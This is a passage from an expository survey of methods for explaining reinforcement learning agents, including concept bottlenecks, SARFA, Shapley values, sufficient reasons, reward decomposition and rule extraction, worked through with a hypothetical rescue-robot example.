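The first step lists the objects and their properties, such as kind, position and size. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate values such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then replace it with a decision tree trained to imitate it. A person can follow the tree to see why the agent acted. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

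Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games. But in their detailed results for Boxing, SCoBots whose concepts the researchers had trimmed scored 69, while the ordinary agents scored 90.

The discovery about Pong described earlier began with one of these trees, which relied mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and found a correlation of 0.996 between their heights over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

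The tree could only show what a SCoBot did, not what an ordinary deep agent did, because the two are different programs. The team tested both agents by hiding the opponent, and both dropped to the level of random play. The team then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

Removing a name from a bottleneck changes the agent itself, unlike removing it from the vocabulary of an explanation written afterwards. If engineers rebuilt the rescue robot with a bottleneck that had no "light on", it would have to learn to use something else, probably people. If they kept the original robot and only took "light on" out of the explanations, it would still dig its way to lamps, but the explanations would no longer show that it was using the light.

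Bottlenecks also have practical drawbacks. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, but a robot in a damaged building has no such list. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced others by a few pixels, scores fell noticeably in only one game, Kangaroo. That test used the small networks, not the trees. Their concepts do not describe the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man. A large vocabulary slows training, which took 12 hours 27 minutes on average with every concept and 7 hours 35 minutes with the trimmed set.

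### Letting another model choose the names

In all these methods, people decide at least part of the vocabulary in advance. *CDE* (2025) argues that predefined concepts may have to change with every new environment. Some recent projects therefore use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents one such system, iTRACE. It builds a new agent in four steps:

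1. A vision-language model receives a short description of the task and some sample images, and lists the features that should matter. For a skiing game, it listed the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The researchers asked 50 times and kept the most common answer.
2. A second model writes code to measure those features, using a program that divides each image into segments. The researchers again asked 50 times, discarded code that failed or always gave the same result, and kept the version whose results came up most often.
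3. A small network learns to imitate the code, which would otherwise make training the agent about 20,000 times slower.
4. A decision tree learns to act on the features through reinforcement learning.

The resulting trees scored close to an ordinary network that worked from the images. However, the researchers checked the small network's measurements against code that the model wrote, so an error in the code would count as correct. Some of the sample labels were wrong, including one that marked a skier as decoration. The researchers argue that the code works as long as some segments have the right labels. They didn't test whether people understood the trees, and used good performance as a stand-in for understanding.

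A model also generates the list of features before the agent exists, so the list reflects what seems likely to matter. Someone planning a rescue would think of people and rubble long before lamps, and the most common of the model's 50 answers would probably be just as conventional. This may be a good way to design an agent, because a decision tree without the feature "light on" cannot base its actions on lamps, but it is a poor way to find out what an existing agent has learned.

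*CDE* uses the output of a vision-language model as a noisy guide during training instead of feeding it directly to the policy. Its concepts are segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. The masks work across many environments because they don't depend on a separate list of concepts for each one, but an explanation in words would still have to describe what each mask shows.

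### What has no name cannot be a reason

Suppose the rescue robot uses a camera, and an expert writes predicates for its battery, people, rubble and unexplored rooms. The expert leaves out lamps because they seem irrelevant to a rescue. When the robot clears rubble, the best available explanation is "its battery was fine, a person was visible and there was rubble ahead". This rule fits every situation that could occur in training. A better method for choosing features or a clearer sentence would not help, because none of the predicates describes the real reason. The explanation also looks complete, so a reader has no cause to suspect that something is missing.

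An expert writing predicates for Pong might well have listed only the ball and the agent's own paddle. SCoBots exposed the mistake because their formulas applied to every pair of objects, including pairs a sensible player would not compare. This is a good reason to start with a broad vocabulary and trim it later, even though training takes longer.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues measured what happens when a vocabulary leaves out another agent. Their Overcooked vocabularies all covered what the cook was holding, the pot and the way to each object. Some also covered what the partner was holding, the partner's direction, or both. They recorded trained cooks over 1,500 games in each of five kitchens and turned these records into policy graphs, which list what a cook did in each described situation and what happened next. New agents then played 500 games by following the graphs.

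In their abstract, the team calls predicates about the partner "crucial" when a task requires cooperation, but the results support this in only one kitchen. That kitchen was divided, with different equipment on each side, so neither cook could make and deliver soup alone, and the new agents needed the partner's direction to score well. In most of the other kitchens, they could do without predicates about the partner. If the team had tested only kitchens where one cook could manage alone, they could reasonably have dropped the partner from the vocabulary. Any explanation of the divided kitchen would then have had to describe teamwork using only terms for things like pots and onions.

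Including the partner made the graphs larger. In the divided kitchen, the two extra predicates raised the number of recorded situations from 1,793 to 4,392. The scores show only that the new agents could play well with a given vocabulary. In two kitchens, new agents that always took the most common recorded action scored higher than the originals, so these agents cannot have been copying the originals exactly.

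### Checking a vocabulary

A practitioner can test whether the names are enough by trying to predict the agent's actions from them alone. For the rescue robot, we can work out by hand how well the best possible predictor would do. The table shows how many actions it would get right with one name missing.

| Vocabulary | Training situations (of 16) | All situations (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| All five names | 16 | 32 |
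| Without "unexplored room nearby" | 16 | 32 |
| Without "person visible" | 16 | 32 |
| Without "light on" | 16 | 24 |
| Without "rubble ahead" | 14 | 28 |
| Without "battery low" | 8 | 16 |

From the training situations alone, a practitioner can discover that the vocabulary lacks "battery low" or "rubble ahead", but not that it lacks "light on". Finding that gap requires situations that separate things that usually occur together, such as a lit room with nobody in it. The most informative cases are pairs of situations that have the same description but lead to different actions. If the robot digs in one room and explores in another, and the vocabulary describes both rooms identically, the robot is responding to something without a name, unless it acts partly at random. For agents that do, the practitioner should compare how often each action occurs in the two situations.

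As with fidelity, a high score does not prove that the agent uses the named features. A low score can also mislead, because the predictor may be too simple to make full use of those features. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects, the trees did worse in six of nine games and the small networks in only one, since a network can work out a distance from two positions. A network is therefore worth trying as well as a tree. If both fail, the vocabulary probably lacks something, but if only the tree fails, adding a named relation may be enough to fix it.

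The score should cover only the agent's actions. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also calculated how well their graphs predicted each action together with the situation that followed. Because a less detailed description is easier to predict, the smallest vocabulary scored best on this measure in all five kitchens, including the divided one, where it was inadequate.

Detectors need their own check against labels from people. If each detector is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three conditions in "battery fine, light on, rubble ahead" will be correct only 86% of the time.

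Finally, newcomers have to apply the names as the system does, which researchers seldom check. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that concept bottlenecks promise interpretability but that few projects test it in human studies. A simple test is to show people new scenes, ask whether each name applies, and compare their answers with the system's. Each name should apply in about half of the scenes used to test it, because otherwise people could score well on a rare feature by always answering no.

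Some of the Overcooked names would probably fail the test. The pot's state is "waiting" when it holds fewer than three onions, but a newcomer could easily think this means the soup is ready to collect. The value "left" for the pot means that the quickest route to it starts with a step to the left, even if the pot is on the right. The rescue robot's "rubble ahead" has a similar problem if the robot counts a single brick as rubble and the person watching does not. Practitioners can reword such names, for example as "pot needs more onions", and then repeat the test with new people.

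## Finding the few features that decided an action

The rescue robot has five readings, but only three of them caused it to clear the rubble. Anyone can find those three by trying all 32 combinations. Fifty yes/no readings would have more than a thousand trillion combinations, so larger agents need a method that finds the deciding features without trying every combination. Researchers have developed several such methods, which suit different questions about the same decision.

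| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which features affect this action and little else? | Change one feature and measure the effect |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Shapley values |
| Which features are enough to guarantee the action? | Minimal sufficient reason |
| What did the agent expect to gain over another action? | Reward decomposition |
| What did the observer not know when they expected something else? | Retraining in an altered environment |

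### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method is to change one feature, run the network again and compare the outputs. Iyer and colleagues did this in Ms. Pac-Man by painting over objects and recording the change in the chosen action's Q-value. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which this score is misleading. White moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but White would be much worse off without it, so removing it lowers the Q-value of every move. The queen therefore looks important to the bishop move.

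Comparing all of the agent's preferences before and after the change causes a different error. Removing one of Black's pawns makes another bishop move more attractive, which shifts the preferences and makes the pawn look important, even though the expected reward of the move White made stays the same.

Puri and colleagues designed a score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), to avoid both errors. For a chosen action â in situation s, it works as follows:

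1. Remove or alter one feature to get a new situation s′, and run the network on both. Keep only the actions available in both.
2. Turn the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax: P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.
3. Calculate the fall in the chosen action's share: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
4. Leave out the chosen action and work out the shares R of the remaining actions in the same way. Measure how far these have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence: D = Σ R(s′, a) ln [R(s′, a) / R(s, a)]. D is zero if nothing has shifted.
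5. Convert the shift into a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1 / (1 + D).
6. Combine the two with a harmonic mean: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The score is a harmonic mean of Δp and K, so it is low if either one is low. The white queen scores low because removing it worsens all moves about equally, which leaves Δp near zero. The pawn scores low because removing it changes how the other moves compare with each other, which lowers K.

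To apply this to the rescue robot, suppose its network estimates Q-values and a rescue is worth 10 points, with γ at 0.9 as before. Trying to rescue someone through rubble wastes a step, and so does recharging a full battery. When the light is off, the network predicts that nobody is here, so every action except exploring delays the search by a step.

| | Actual situation | Light off | No rubble |
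|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of clear | 9 | 6.56 | 9 |
| Q-value of rescue | 8.1 | 6.56 | 10 |
| Q-value of recharge | 8.1 | 6.56 | 9 |
| Q-value of explore | 7.29 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| Share of clear | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fall in that share, Δp | | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of the other actions, K | | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SARFA score, S | | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Removing the person doesn't change any of the Q-values, so SARFA gives the person a score of zero. It can therefore tell the lamp from the person, as long as someone tests it on a lit room with nobody in it.

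The lamp scores slightly less than the rubble because switching it off also makes exploring look much better than rescuing. That penalty makes sense for the pawn, but it is harder to justify for the lamp, because the robot would not dig at all without it. A feature that affects several choices at once can get a low score even when the action depends on it completely.

The scores also depend on the size of the rewards. If a rescue earned 100 points instead of 10, every Q-value would be ten times as large and the robot would make the same choices. But the score for rubble would rise to 0.74 and the score for the light would drop to 0.19. A newcomer who saw a picture shaded by these scores would conclude that the light hardly mattered.

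Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. SARFA matched the players' choices better than earlier scores did, and combining its two parts with a harmonic mean worked better than using a plain average. These results are evidence that the maps are plausible to experts, but weaker evidence about why the program moved as it did, since a chess engine's move may depend on pieces that no human player would mark.

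Changing one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, describe a driver who can pay at a toll gate with either a pass or cash. If she has both, she drives straight to the gate. Removing only the pass or only the cash would not change her action, so each scores zero. With neither, she would have to go to a cash machine first. A method has to remove features in combination to detect that they matter.

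### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Applied to an agent, they treat the features as the players. Start with no features known and add them one at a time, recording how much the result changes as each is added. Repeat this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

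Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i. The number of features in C is |C|, and v(C) is the result when only those features are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The driver's pass and cash each get half the credit, because whichever comes first accounts for the entire change in the result.

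*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, so all three have a Shapley value of ⅓.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole change in the result.
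- Two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- A feature that never has any effect gets nothing.
- If an agent follows a mixture of two policies, each feature's share is the same mixture of its shares under the two.

These conditions leave open what v should measure. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish three options. To explain the agent's behaviour, v can be the probability of the chosen action. To explain a prediction, it can be the agent's estimate of its return. To explain performance, it can be the return the agent would actually get if it saw only the features in C whenever it was in this situation and all the features everywhere else.

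The three can give quite different answers. In one of their small grids, going north is the best move from every square. When they divided up the Q-value of going north, the agent's row number received −0.5 in one square, because knowing the row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north whether or not it knew its row, so the row contributes nothing to performance. They also describe a car at a junction where both routes are equally short. The car turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign gets a large share of the credit for behaviour but none for performance.

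A feature's share can also be negative. A simulated taxi that has not yet picked up its passenger performs worse if it knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting, because it becomes more likely to head for the destination too early. Someone who asks why the rescue robot started digging wants to know about its behaviour, so v should be the probability of "clear".

A network can't run with a reading missing, so whoever calculates v(C) must fill in the features outside C. One way, which researchers call conditional, is to use only situations that the agent really visits and that match the known features, weighted by how often they occur:

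v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features) π(s′, a)

The sum is over situations s′, and π(s′, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in s′. The other method, called marginal, keeps the known values and copies the rest from any visited situation, even if the resulting combination never occurs. The table shows both methods for the rescue robot's decision to clear, with its 16 training situations equally common. The probability of clearing is 0.125 with nothing known and 1 with everything known, so the difference to divide among the features is 0.875.

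| Feature | Matching situations only (conditional) | Mixed situations (marginal) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fine | 0.323 | 0.292 |
| Rubble ahead | 0.323 | 0.292 |
| Light on | 0.115 | 0.292 |
| Person visible | 0.115 | 0 |
| Unexplored room nearby | 0 | 0 |

When only matching situations count, knowing about the person is just as informative as knowing about the light, so the two split the credit. A newcomer reading that column would wrongly conclude that the robot responds to people as much as to lights and that neither matters much.

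Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so 5 features have 32 sets and 20 have more than a million, and each set requires an average over many situations. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce the computation by training two more networks, one to estimate v(C) from inputs with some features hidden and the other to produce the shares directly. A final correction spreads any discrepancy equally over the features so that the shares add up. They prove that the results would be exact with flexible enough networks and perfect training, but in practice the shares are one network's estimates of what another network does.

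Even exact Shapley values do not show which combinations of features are enough to produce an action, which a newcomer needs to know. If the parliament changed its rules so that all three parties had to agree, each party's Shapley value would still be ⅓, although a law would now need three parties instead of two. Likewise, an observer who sees equal shares for battery, light and rubble cannot tell whether the robot needs all three before it will dig.

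### Minimal sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set Z of feature values from the current situation s that fixes the action:

π(s′) = π(s) for every situation s′ that has the same values as s on Z

Listing every feature always satisfies this definition but explains nothing, so people look for a minimal one. Selvey and colleagues describe a simple search. Start with everything, try leaving out one feature at a time, and put it back if any remaining situation would lead to a different action. For the rescue robot's decision to clear:

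1. Leave out "person visible". The robot still clears whether or not a person is there, so this stays out.
2. Leave out "unexplored room nearby". The robot still clears, so this stays out too.
3. Leave out "light on". With the light off, the robot would explore, so this goes back.
4. Leave out "battery fine". With the battery low, the robot would recharge, so this goes back.
5. Leave out "rubble ahead". With no rubble, the robot would rescue, so this goes back.

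The search ends with "battery fine, light on, rubble ahead", the same reason found earlier by counting situations. This suits a newcomer better than a list of scores because they can use it directly to predict what the robot will do.

For a real network, a program can't check every situation one by one. Selvey and colleagues translate the network into mathematical constraints and use a solver to look for a situation that fits the remaining values but leads to a different action. If the solver proves that there is none, the feature can stay out. The proof covers every situation the constraints allow, whereas a test on recorded situations covers only those.

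They also explain whole sequences of actions. In their example, the driver has neither a pass nor cash, and her policy sends her to a cash machine. There, she withdraws cash if it is sunny and otherwise buys a pass online. The weather makes no difference to her first action, but it has to appear in the reason for the full sequence. Seeing "sunny" in an explanation of how to pay a toll would alert a reader that the policy oddly depends on the weather.

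The solver limits how far this method can scale. Standard networks were too large for it, so Selvey and colleagues trained networks with most of their parts pruned away. They tested the method on small planning problems, such as a robot carrying balls between two rooms. Most explanations needed only a quarter of the inputs, but explaining some sequences took over a thousand separate runs of the solver.

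A minimal reason isn't always the shortest one. Suppose the rescue robot has a switch that is on and makes it clear rubble whatever its other readings are. If the search removes the switch first, the other features still decide the action, and the search ends with battery, light and rubble. If it removes the other features first, it ends with the switch alone. Both reasons are minimal, but the first is three times as long. In Selvey and colleagues' experiments, the order of removal made little difference to the length in three of the four types of problem.

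Finding the shortest reason is harder than finding a minimal one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard each task is for three kinds of model.

| Model | Check whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Decide whether one with at most k features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (one weighted sum and a cut-off) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
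| Decision diagram (includes decision trees) | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Network with several layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

If a problem can be solved in polynomial time, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes it manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, which here means a single situation that fits the reason but leads to another action. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, because a program has to search for a short set of features and also rule out every counterexample to it.

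Dropping features one at a time needs only one check per feature and avoids the hardest problem, which is finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the action. But for a neural network, each check can take impractically long. The results showing this concern the worst case and apply to models with yes/no inputs and outputs. They still matter for agents because whether to take an action, such as "clear", is a yes/no question. No method can guarantee quick answers for every network policy unless standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, are wrong. A particular network may be much easier to check, and with five features the problem is trivial.

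### Comparing expected rewards

A sufficient reason tells the observer what the robot responded to but not what it stood to gain. The reward bars that Anderson and colleagues showed to students displayed expected gains and losses, with a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c. The difference between two actions splits into the same parts:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, shorten the comparison by keeping only the differences that matter. Suppose the rescue robot's estimates for clearing, compared with exploring, are these:

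| Kind of reward | Clear minus explore |
|---|---|
| Rescue | +3.0 |
| Route opened | +2.0 |
| Time | +0.2 |
| Energy | −2.5 |
| Damage | −1.0 |

A minimal sufficient explanation has two parts. The method finds the gains that matter by adding up the losses, which total 3.5, and then adding gains, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. The rescue alone is not enough, at 3.0. The rescue and the opened route together are worth 5.0, so the explanation includes both and leaves out the time saved.

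To find the losses that matter, take the smallest gain out of that set and see what is left. Without the opened route, 3.0 remains. The losses to mention are the smallest set that adds up to more than this. Energy comes to only 2.5, so the explanation must also include damage. If energy were the only cost, the prospect of a rescue would justify digging by itself, but the risk of damage means that the robot needs the opened route as well. In symbols, with M as a set of kinds of reward:

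gains to mention = smallest M with Σ Δ_c > total losses

losses to mention = smallest M with Σ (−Δ_c) > gains mentioned − smallest of those gains

These explanations can be very short. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues tested an earlier version on an agent that collects fruit while avoiding lightning and receives nine kinds of reward. For the vast majority of pairs of actions, a single kind of reward was enough to justify preferring one action to the other.

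The separate Q-values are useful only if they are all based on the same future actions. One existing training method calculates each reward's Q-value as if the agent will next take whichever action is best for that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the Q-value for gold was calculated as if the agent could still go and collect gold. They avoid this by choosing the next action with the highest total Q-value and updating every separate Q-value as if the agent will take that action. They prove that each one then settles on its correct value when a table can hold all the values.

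In a simulated moon landing, this kind of explanation attributed the agent's actions near the landing pad to small extra rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, which designers add to speed up training. The reward for the actual landing had almost no influence. The designers had not expected this, because avoiding a crash should have mattered most at that point.

Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote for people who build agents, so a newcomer would need plainer names for some of these rewards. A more serious drawback is that the rewards show what the agent expects, not what it sees. In a lit room with nobody in it, the rescue robot's network would produce the same +3.0 for a rescue, and the explanation would not identify the lamp as the reason.

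### Answering what the observer expected

When an observer asks about a particular alternative, one condition can be enough to explain why the robot didn't choose it. As in the earlier contrastive answers, rubble ahead rules out a rescue, a light rules out exploring, and an adequately charged battery rules out recharging. Each condition rules out its action whatever the robot's other readings are. Together they fully explain why the robot chose clearing, because they rule out every other action.

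Searching for the smallest change that would have produced the expected action gives the same answers. Without the rubble, the robot would have chosen to rescue, and with the light off, it would have chosen to explore. Barceló and colleagues studied the closely related problem of whether changing at most k inputs can change the output. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for perceptrons and decision diagrams but is NP-complete for networks with several layers. It is therefore easier in the worst case than finding the shortest sufficient reason.

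Sometimes an agent's action surprises an observer because they don't know an important fact about the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this case called Reinforcement Learning Policy Explanation. The observer states what they expected the agent to do. A program then alters a model of the environment, retrains the agent in the altered version and checks whether it behaves as expected. If it does, the alteration points to what the observer was missing.

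Their example is a taxi that drives away from its passenger. The program first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still doesn't go straight to the passenger, so an overlooked wall doesn't explain the detour. The program then removes the need for fuel, and the taxi heads for the passenger, which suggests that the observer didn't know the taxi had to refuel first. Other alterations leave out part of the taxi's situation, remove the randomness from an action's results or, with several taxis, let two of them occupy the same square.

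This method can only find explanations among the alterations someone has listed, and the observer must be able to understand each alteration. Retraining also produces a new agent, so the result shows what training would lead to in a different environment. The original network may not respond to the altered feature.

That difference can be useful for the rescue robot. Suppose an observer sees the robot pass an injured person in an unlit room and asks why it didn't stop. If the list includes an alteration that puts some people in the dark during training, the retrained robot will learn to go to people, as the observer expected. The explanation is then that the original robot had only found people next to lamps. This explains how the robot got its habit, whereas a sufficient reason describes the habit. Someone deciding whether to rely on the robot needs to know about the habit first.

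### Why the methods disagree

Two methods can rank the same features differently without either being wrong. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues described a square in one of their grids where knowing the agent's column makes the best move more likely than knowing its row does. But column and row contribute equally to performance there, because knowing only the column also makes the worst move more likely. Similarly, the rescue robot's lamp has a slightly lower SARFA score than the rubble, has the same Shapley value as the rubble when mixed situations count, and is the entire answer to "why not explore?"

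The disagreement about the person is more serious, because it concerns a fact about the robot. SARFA gives the person no credit, while one version of the Shapley values gives the person as much as the lamp. Sufficient reasons have the same problem. If only the 16 training situations count, "battery fine, person visible, rubble ahead" guarantees that the robot will clear, and so does the same reason with "light on" in place of "person visible". The search keeps the lamp if it tries leaving out the person first, and otherwise keeps the person. Neither reason can be shortened, and no recorded situation contradicts either.

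Beechey and colleagues defend using only situations that the agent visits. Mixing features can create impossible situations, and they argue that a network's response to these can't be interpreted. They illustrate the effect of their choice with a car that reads the direction and distance on road signs. The car meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", so either item is enough to predict its turn, and each would get half the credit even if the car never used the distance.

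Some researchers, cited by Beechey and colleagues, object that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. Beechey and colleagues reply that networks usually make some use of every feature, so the case rarely arises outside contrived examples. The rescue robot is such an example, but the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle were not contrived. A method that splits the credit between two features that move together would not have shown whether those agents followed the ball or the paddle.

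Explanations can also become longer than necessary when they must hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose the rescue robot had two gauges on the same battery that always agreed, and its network made it recharge if either was low. A reason for not recharging that held for every combination would have to mention both gauges, even though they never differ. Selvey and colleagues note that ruling out impossible situations can make explanations much simpler.

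The training records contain neither a disagreement between the two gauges nor an empty room with a lamp on. Two working gauges on one battery can't disagree, so an explanation can safely ignore that combination. But someone can easily leave a lamp on in an empty room, so the explanation should take that case into account. The records don't show which of the missing combinations are possible, so whoever prepares the explanation needs knowledge of the world to decide which to exclude.

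If only the records are available, running the search in several orders at least reveals the problem, because it produces one reason with "light on" and another with "person visible". An explanation that gives only one of these reasons is partly a guess, and most people would guess "person visible".

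## Rewriting the policy as a short set of rules

A sufficient reason covers only one decision, and people would soon have too many reasons to remember if every decision had its own. Researchers therefore compress a record of many decisions into rules for the whole policy. These rules can be written as sentences, a decision tree, a graph or a logic program. Compression always loses some information, usually about rare situations first.

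### From a truth table to a sentence

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), Hayes and Shah let an operator ask a robot when it takes a given action. The method has five steps:

1. A programmer writes predicates, such as "battery low".
2. A program goes through a record of the robot's behaviour and turns each situation into a row of yes and no answers.
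3. The program collects the rows in which the robot took the action. These form a truth table.
4. It shortens the table with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s technique for simplifying logical expressions. The algorithm merges any two rows that differ in only one answer and drops that predicate. When no more rows will merge, it keeps the fewest merged rows that still cover the whole table.
5. It fills in a template, with "and" between the conditions in a row and "or" between rows.

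The rescue robot clears rubble in 4 of its 32 situations. Those four rows have the same values for battery, light and rubble, and differ only in whether a person is visible and whether an unexplored room is nearby. Merging the rows removes those two conditions and leaves the rule "I clear rubble when my battery is fine and a light is on and there is rubble ahead."

The result depends on how the algorithm treats rows that never occurred. The robot's training record contains only 16 of the 32 rows. If the algorithm assumes that the robot would not clear rubble in the missing rows, it cannot drop the condition about the person, and the rule has four conditions. If it can fill in the missing rows in whatever way makes the rule shorter, it finds two equally short rules, one with "light on" and one with "person visible".

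The method also becomes slow as the number of predicates grows. With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible rows, and the algorithm may have to consider even more merged rows. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write that its work grows as 3ⁿ/n, which is about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20. Rewriting the ten Overcooked predicates as yes/no tests would produce many more predicates.

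When Terra and colleagues ran the method, it produced no explanation for two of their four tasks. They had divided each of the agent's readings into "high" and "low", and at least one action appeared in the record with every combination of these values. If an agent pushes a cart to the left under every combination, the algorithm merges the conditions until none remain. The algorithm also handles each action separately, so it can give the same condition for two actions.

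### Training a tree to imitate the agent

A decision tree takes less computation to produce, because the usual learning algorithms add one test at a time. The simplest approach is to record the agent's situations and actions and train a tree to predict the actions. When the tree controls the robot, however, one mistake can lead to a situation the agent never encountered. The tree has no example to follow there and is likely to make another mistake.

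Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's method VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by collecting examples from the tree's own runs:

1. Run the agent, record what it does and train a tree on the record.
2. Run the tree. For each situation it reaches, ask the agent what it would have done, and add the answer to the record.
3. Train a new tree on the larger record, choosing examples in proportion to a weight.
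4. Repeat the last two steps, and keep the best tree.

Asking the agent is easy, since a program can run its network on any situation. The weight is the difference between the Q-value of the agent's own choice, V(s), and that of the worst available action:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

A situation gets a low weight if every action leads to a similar result, and a high one if a mistake there could make the result much worse. The table shows the rescue robot's weights, calculated from the Q-values in the previous section. The last row assumes that a robot with a low battery runs out of power and rescues nobody if it does anything except recharge.

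| Situation | Agent's action | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fine, light on, rubble ahead | Clear | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| Battery fine, light on, no rubble | Rescue | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Battery fine, light off | Explore | 7.29 | 6.56 | 0.73 |
| Battery low, light on, rubble ahead | Recharge | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The low-battery situation counts nearly five times as much as the decision to clear rubble, so the new tree is more likely to include a test for it. However, the weights depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. When an injured person lies in a dark room, the robot's network predicts that nobody is there, so the situation gets a weight of only 0.73 and VIPER would treat it as one of the least important decisions to copy correctly.

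### Policy graphs

Rules and trees show which action the agent will take next, but not what happens afterward. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents the policy as a graph that includes this information. Each node is a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and arrows show which group the agent moves to next and how often.

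Their program first sorts recorded situations by the action the agent takes. It then looks for features that make a difference to the expected return within each group. For a yes/no feature, the importance is

I = |q₀ − q₁| √(p₀p₁)

Here q₁ is the average expected return in the group's situations where the feature is present, and q₀ is the average where it is absent. p₁ and p₀ are the shares of situations with and without the feature. The program splits the group that contains the most important feature, recalculates the importances, and repeats this until they are all below a chosen limit. To label the arrows, it counts how often recorded steps lead from one group to another.

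Suppose the rescue robot's battery is low, and light and rubble are each present half of the time. The robot always recharges, but its expected return averages 8.55 with a light on and 6.56 without. The light therefore has an importance of about 1, compared with about 0.2 for the rubble. The program splits the group into recharging in a lit room and recharging in the dark. The split is sensible because the robot goes on to clear or rescue after recharging in a lit room, and to explore after recharging in the dark.

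The work grows in proportion to the number of recorded steps and to the square of the number of features, which is far slower than the growth of a truth table. However, the graph is approximate, because two situations can have the same action and expected return for different reasons, and the arrows assume that the next group depends only on the current one. The splits also show only how situations with the same action differ, so a reader needs a further description of each node to learn what separates clearing from recharging.

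CAPS, which McCalmon, Le and colleagues published in 2022, writes descriptions in English from predicates the user has defined. It groups situations with a form of decision tree, and the user can choose a smaller but less accurate graph. In the team's user study, people who had a CAPS graph interpreted trained agents correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The descriptions probably account for much of this difference, since a newcomer can learn little from a node that shows only an identifier and an action.

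### Rules with variables

A tree treats "car 3 is close" and "car 4 is close" as unrelated features, so it may need a separate branch for each car. A logic program can use a variable instead, as in "slow down if any car is close". Inductive logic programming searches for rules of this kind that fit a set of examples.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, apply this to an agent that drives through a simulated junction with up to 14 other vehicles. The agent can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. The researchers wrote predicates for whether another vehicle is within a given distance, crossing the junction, in the same lane or directly in front. Each recorded step became an example that listed the situation, the action the agent took and the two it didn't. A program called ILASP searched for the shortest set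 of rules that produced the action taken and excluded the others. According to the rules it found, the agent set its speed mainly by its distance from the vehicles crossing the junction, and sped up only if no other vehicle was in the way.

To check how well the rules describe each action, Veronese and colleagues calculate an activation rate:

α(a) = (times the agent took a and the rules also gave a) / (times the agent took a)

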